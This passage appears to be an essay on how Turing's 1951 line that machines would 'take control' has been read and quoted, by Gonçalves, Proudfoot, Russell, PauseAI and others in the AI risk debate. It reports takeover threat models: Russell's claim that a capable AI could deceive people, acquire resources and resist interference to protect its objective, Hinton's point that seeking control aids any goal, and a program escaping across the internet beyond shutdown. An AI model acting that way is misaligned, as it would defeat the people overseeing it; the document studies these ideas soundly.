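Gonçalves agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks the irony had a narrower target. On this reading, Turing wanted intelligent machines to deflate "chauvinists of all kinds", especially intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. Gonçalves quotes Denis Williams, who knew Turing at King's College, Cambridge, and remembered that with him "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled". Hodges describes Turing's manner in much the same way.

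The evidence for this target is strong. Turing singled out the masters in 1947, and intellectuals in 1948, in 1950 and in the lecture. Hodges had already connected the "gibberish" of 1947 with a letter to *The Times* from Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, who had written that machines could imitate only the unconscious, automatic part of the brain. Hodges calls this "not the most tactful policy" on Turing's part, while Gonçalves thinks Turing was tactless on purpose.

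The rest of the interpretation has less support. Gonçalves argues that Turing's machines would help spread power more evenly because individuals would educate them, not companies or states. His evidence for individual owners includes Newman's memory of Turing imagining people boasting that their machine had "said such a funny thing this morning". The remark likens machines to children, but it isn't a theory of how to distribute power. If the machines took control, as Turing said they would, the power that intellectuals lost would go to the machines, not to ordinary people. Gonçalves also thinks that Turing imagined machines with limited agency, more like intellectual and educational tools, but such machines would not take control as Turing predicted.

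In the broadcast, Turing said that "we" should feel humbled "as a species", so he did not mean only intellectuals. Gonçalves compares Turing's irony to that of the philosopher David Hume, who used it to protect himself when his opinions were unwelcome. But Turing did not hide his opinions. He wrote in 1950 that "no useful purpose is served by concealing these beliefs", and he had already shared them with *The Times*.

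Gonçalves therefore agrees with Hodges that Turing sincerely believed in intelligent machines. He goes further in treating their rise as something Turing hoped for, and he interprets "control" as the defeat of an elite. Turing did write of hope, but also of unease, danger and anxiety, and he never said whether a world run by machines would be better or worse.

### Fifty years, a hundred years or a thousand

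Turing's estimates of when all this might happen look inconsistent until one sees what each of them refers to.

| Date | What Turing was estimating | His estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | An average questioner in the imitation game has at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes | About 50 years |
| May 1951 | It is "extremely difficult" to tell from typed answers whether a person or a machine is replying | Probably by the end of the century |
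| May 1951 | Machines surpass people in intelligence | Almost certainly within 1,000 years, if it happens at all |
| January 1952 | A machine has a chance in the test with "no questions barred" | At least 100 years |

The 70 per cent in Turing's 1950 prediction is the questioner's success rate, so the machine has to fool people only three times in ten. Copeland points out that some commentators have mistakenly credited Turing with predicting that machines would succeed 70 per cent of the time.

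Turing's thousand-year estimate for machines surpassing people does not conflict with his fifty-year estimate for machines imitating them. He gave a thousand-year and an end-of-century estimate in the same broadcast, so he evidently thought of surpassing people and imitating them as different achievements. "Within the next millennium" is also an outer limit, and surpassing could come much sooner.

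The January 1952 discussion is harder to reconcile with the others. Newman said that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, and Turing replied, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say." Copeland thinks that this prediction concerns a more substantial success than the 1950 one, namely that before 2052 no computer will pass for a person, with no questions barred, as often as a man passes for a woman in the original version of the game. This explains the difference from 1950, when Turing allowed only five minutes and a modest rate of deception. It fits the broadcast less well, because Turing thought then that by about 2000 it would probably be extremely difficult to tell machine from person, which sounds like more than standing a chance. Either he had a short or easy examination in mind, or he had become more cautious in the eight months between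 the two programmes.

Proudfoot uses Turing's words "remote" and "at least 100 years" to argue that the time to plan for utopia or disaster is far off, if it ever comes. In 2018 she saw no reason in AI's progress to doubt Turing's dates. Gonçalves, writing after the arrival of ChatGPT, thought that recent systems had made it more realistic to expect machines to outstrip people. Even on Turing's own figures, Proudfoot's argument is selective, because she leaves out his two estimates that pointed to the end of the twentieth century. Turing also drew a different conclusion, that the danger was close enough to worry about.

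## How has the "take control" line been used in the debate about AI risk?

People who warn about AI now quote the end of the Heretical Theory lecture as an early warning, usually leaving out its reference to *Erewhon*. The most prominent of them is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

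### Russell's testimony and speeches

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, submitted for a July 2023 US Senate subcommittee hearing on how to regulate AI, Russell (2023) asks how people can "maintain power, forever" over machines that will become more powerful than they are. He says Turing answered this question in 1951, and quotes his predictions that machine thinking would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell uses an ellipsis in place of the remarks between them about the machines not dying and talking to each other, and he omits the end of Turing's last sentence, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*".

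Turing predicted that people would lose control, but in the lecture he didn't consider how they might keep it, which is Russell's question. Russell uses the quotation to show that the danger is an old worry which people have "largely ignored". He compares the warning to an email from an alien civilisation saying it will arrive in fifty years, to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. The fifty years is Russell's figure, as Turing gave no date in the lecture. Russell thinks humanity has now read the email, and cites a May 2023 statement, signed by all three witnesses at the hearing, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. He recommends licences for AI providers, a new agency, and a rule that providers must be able to shut down a system and every copy of it.

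Russell also supplies the step that Turing left out before his "therefore". Developers give an AI system an objective, and like King Midas they may get what they asked for instead of what they wanted. A sufficiently intelligent system can then protect its objective by acquiring resources, deceiving people and stopping them from interfering. It can do this without any wish to rule, and without a body, because it can send emails, buy things and hire people. Russell's case for regulation rests on this argument, so restoring *Erewhon* to the quotation would not weaken it. Restoring the words he replaced with an ellipsis might even strengthen it, because they include two of Turing's reasons.

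At the hearing, Russell (*AI Regulation*, 2023) combined Turing's two predictions, so that the takeover follows once AI "outstrips our feeble powers". His version leaves out "it seems probable" and "at some stage", and it loses the interval of unknown length that Turing had allowed between machines outstripping people and taking control. For senators deciding how quickly to act, losing that interval matters more than leaving out Turing's reference to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

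In *What will happen if we succeed with artificial intelligence?*, a speech at a banquet in Oslo for the Kavli science prizes, Russell quotes only Turing's words about control, leaving out the reference to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and adds, "Hurt, in other words, and lots of it." He takes "hurt" from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1609 that the mechanical arts serve "as well for hurt as for remedy". Russell's other examples of hurt are climate change and nuclear weapons. The omission matters because Turing did not say that the machines would hurt anyone, and the fictional writer in Butler's novel expects them to treat people kindly, even if they "rule us with a rod of iron". Russell could reply that comfortable subjection is still a great harm, but he would have had to argue for that if he had included the reference.

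Russell's remedy is a humble machine that aims only to further human interests but knows that it doesn't know what they are. It would learn about them by observing and communicating with people, and Russell says mathematics can guarantee that it would always be willing to be turned off. Turing had thought that people might keep control by turning off the power but would still feel humbled.

According to an abstract in the University of Pittsburgh's *Stuart Russell, PhD*, Russell planned to argue in another lecture that Turing was right to be concerned "but wrong to think that doom is inevitable". Turing never said that doom was inevitable. Without calling it doom, he told his audience what they would have to expect if people built such machines.

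### Turing's nephew and the missing novel

Michael Baxter's Information Age article *Alan Turing’s nephew issues warning about artificial intelligence* reports a conference talk by the nephew, Sir John Dermot Turing. He said that AI consisted of separate systems for jobs such as recognising faces or driving cars, and that these could not take over the planet. But he thought someone might soon write a "super algorithm" that joined them together, much as Charles Darwin had drawn the scattered work of earlier naturalists into one theory. He said nobody could then shut it down, because it would spread across the internet and have "escaped in the instant that it is invented". He also complained that a leading textbook co-written by Russell, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, paid too little attention to the danger.

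Baxter adds Turing's line himself, after the nephew has finished. He quotes it from "At some stage" to "take control" and ends with a full stop, so readers have no sign that the sentence continues. He may not have known that it did. In the same article, he quotes Turing as telling *The Times* in 1949 that machines would "compute on equal terms" with people. Turing had said "compete", so Baxter was probably not working from the originals.

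If the quotation included Turing's reference to *Erewhon*, it would fit the nephew's warning less neatly. He fears a program that escapes at once and that nobody can switch off, whereas Butler's writer fears machines that take over too slowly for anyone to notice, and that people could switch off but would starve without. The novel better suits the nephew's advice to prepare before it is too late, because the Erewhonians do act in time, although they do so by destroying their machines, which he wasn't recommending.

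### Shorter versions

Some writers cut the sentence further. A column on regulation, City AM's *AI governance*, begins with the line but replaces "therefore" with an ellipsis, which hides that Turing was drawing a conclusion. The columnist then discusses the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 countries had promised for advanced AI. Turing's prediction has little bearing on that code and serves mainly to link the subject to a famous early thinker.

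APC, an international network of groups that work on internet rights, quotes Turing as predicting that "we should expect the machines to take control", which leaves out "have to" before "expect". The introduction to the published version of Russell's Oslo speech makes almost the same change. The omission matters because "have to" shows that the prediction depends on an assumption. Without those words, a modern reader would read "we should expect" as an unconditional forecast.

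The campaign group PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, quotes Turing more fully. PauseAI's *Quotes* opens with his prediction and includes the machines that "sharpen their wits", but omits *Erewhon* and the remark that the machines would not die. Next, it quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, who says that an effective system must be able to set its own subgoals, and that getting more control is a subgoal that helps with almost any goal. Like Russell's argument about objectives, this connects intelligence with power, and placing it next to Turing's prediction makes the page more persuasive.

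### Bletchley Park and afterwards

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where Turing had broken codes. The think tank Centre for Future Generations quoted his prediction that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and suggested that he "would probably have approved of the summit's caution". That is a guess, and Turing's own remarks only partly support it. He told radio listeners that anxiety was reasonable, but he never proposed slowing the research, and he made fun of people who opposed it.

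In *Global leaders warn AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ harm*, their news report on the Bletchley summit, Satariano and Specia used the last sentence of Turing's 1950 paper, which says that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty that needs doing. They thought this summed up the mood of the policymakers and researchers there. In the paper, though, the work that needed doing was building thinking machines, while many people at the summit had come to discuss how to restrain them.

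In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan told delegates that some of the risks on the agenda were contentious, but she quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, one of Turing's wartime colleagues: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The sentence comes from a 1964 paper in which Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

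The blogger jefftk (2026) writes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that he had only seen people cite one paragraph of Good's paper, the one that ends with the sentence Donelan quotes. When he read the rest, he found that the paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thinks Good was afraid that people would destroy themselves without one. In context, then, the sentence Donelan quotes comes from an author who wanted the machine built soon. Restoring Turing's reference to *Erewhon*, by contrast, changes how the machines take control and perhaps how the sentence sounds, but not his expectation that they will.

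By 2025 Turing's prediction was being quoted in work on national security policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) quote the phrase "outstrip our feeble powers" but make little use of the rest of the paragraph. They focus on how rival states would act. A state that lost control of a very powerful AI would endanger every other state, and one that kept control might dominate the rest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects, and compare this to the threat of nuclear retaliation.

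This argument depends more on Turing's claim about speed than on his claim about control, because a slow advance would give governments time to respond in other ways. Yet the lecture offers little support for the claim about speed. Turing also did not discuss people using obedient machines to control other people, which worries Hendrycks and colleagues as much as a loss of control does. *Erewhon* is closer to another danger on their list, "erosion of control".

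In October 2026 the Spanish blogger Alvy (2026) presented the lecture as a prophetic essay in *Maquinaria inteligente*. Alvy's summary mentions Turing's theory of intelligent machines, his replies to objections and what the machines might do, but not the lecture's closing prediction that they would take control.

### Objections to enlisting Turing

Diane Proudfoot, who reads Turing's remarks as mockery, is the main critic of using them this way. Her 2015 article sets his words beside a warning by Russell, Stephen Hawking and two other physicists that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. In a 2018 post for Oxford University Press, she calls such views "more akin to the targets of Turing's mockery". If she is right, Russell has been quoting Turing in support of a view that Turing would have mocked.

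Her quotation is no more faithful than his. In 2015 she joined Turing's thousand-year estimate from the May 1951 broadcast to the line about control from the lecture with the words "And then, he said". Her version can make the takeover seem a thousand years away, and Russell's spoken version makes it follow as soon as machines get ahead, but Turing said neither.

Proudfoot also argues by analogy. In 2018 she wrote that nobody calls today's space travel a catastrophic risk just because future astronauts might bring back incurable diseases from distant solar systems. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because NASA took this kind of precaution in 1969, when it quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon in case they had brought back microbes. The analogy also assumes that advanced AI is as remote as travel between the stars, but by November 2026 jefftk was citing a forecast that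 an intelligence explosion would begin in 2027.

A milder doubt appears in a Prospect article on the Reith Lectures, which Russell gave for the BBC. The writer combines lines from the lecture and the broadcast, presents them all as Turing's view in 1950, and wonders whether he was expressing fear ("if indeed fear it was"). That is a fair question about the lecture, because Turing shows no sign of fear in its closing paragraph. In the broadcast, however, he said that the danger "can give us anxiety". Russell did not quote those words to the Senate, though they would have supported the word "warning" better than the lines he did quote.

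### Hodges on Bostrom, Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute

Hodges has written little about this debate. His main comments are on his page about the Turing test in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, and they start from Turing's 1950 paper. He says that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in "How long before superintelligence?", gives "essentially the same argument" as Turing, "though without worrying so much about the objections". He says the same of an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec on when computer hardware would match the human brain.

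Bostrom and Moravec used a method similar to Turing's. Turing estimated how much storage a machine would need to imitate a person and when engineers would be able to provide it. Bostrom and Moravec estimated the brain's computing power and used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to work out when computers would reach it. Hodges says Turing's figure of 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte, now seems "ridiculously low", but this was Turing's lowest estimate for the whole brain, and he thought a tenth of it would be enough for the imitation game. Hodges credits Turing with seeing that the speed of light would limit computers, but notes that he did not foresee how small their parts would become.

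Hodges does not extend the comparison to danger. Bostrom became best known for a later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about how people might lose control of machines that outstrip them. The Heretical Theory lecture is a closer precursor to that book than the 1950 paper, in which no machine takes control.

Hodges comes closest to discussing AI risk when he describes transhumanists, people who hope that technology will transform human abilities. He calls machines surpassing humans the logical consequence of Turing's thesis, and says that transhumanists treat this as "a completely serious starting-point". His example is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit that expected humanity to create a powerful AI "in the coming decades" and said it existed to confront "both the opportunity and the risk". Hodges comments only that the British government is "apparently"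 taking this seriously now. He also reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil attracted much attention in 2008 by predicting human-level AI by 2030. He doesn't say whether he agrees with any of them, or mention that Turing gave a similar warning in 1951.

Hodges gives his own opinion in one sentence: "Whether any real progress has been made towards actual Artificial Intelligence is doubtful." The page is undated, but this sentence follows a note about a photograph taken in 2002, so he may have written it soon afterwards. He must have written the passage on Kurzweil in 2008 or later, and probably described the Singularity Institute before 2013, when it changed its name. He could have added the comment about the British government later.

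The remark about progress is now out of date, because by late 2026 AI systems were helping to automate AI research. When jefftk read Good's paper that November, he discussed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published an appendix that Claude had written on the technical ideas he did not feel qualified to judge.

In 2026 Hodges wrote in the *Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that he was phasing its pages out. He had started them in 1995, when one person could still hope to collect everything about Turing on the web, and by 2026 they were full of broken links. He calls the principle behind the collection "obsolete", not the opinions in it. He plans to move its comments and references into a more systematic update of his biography of Turing.
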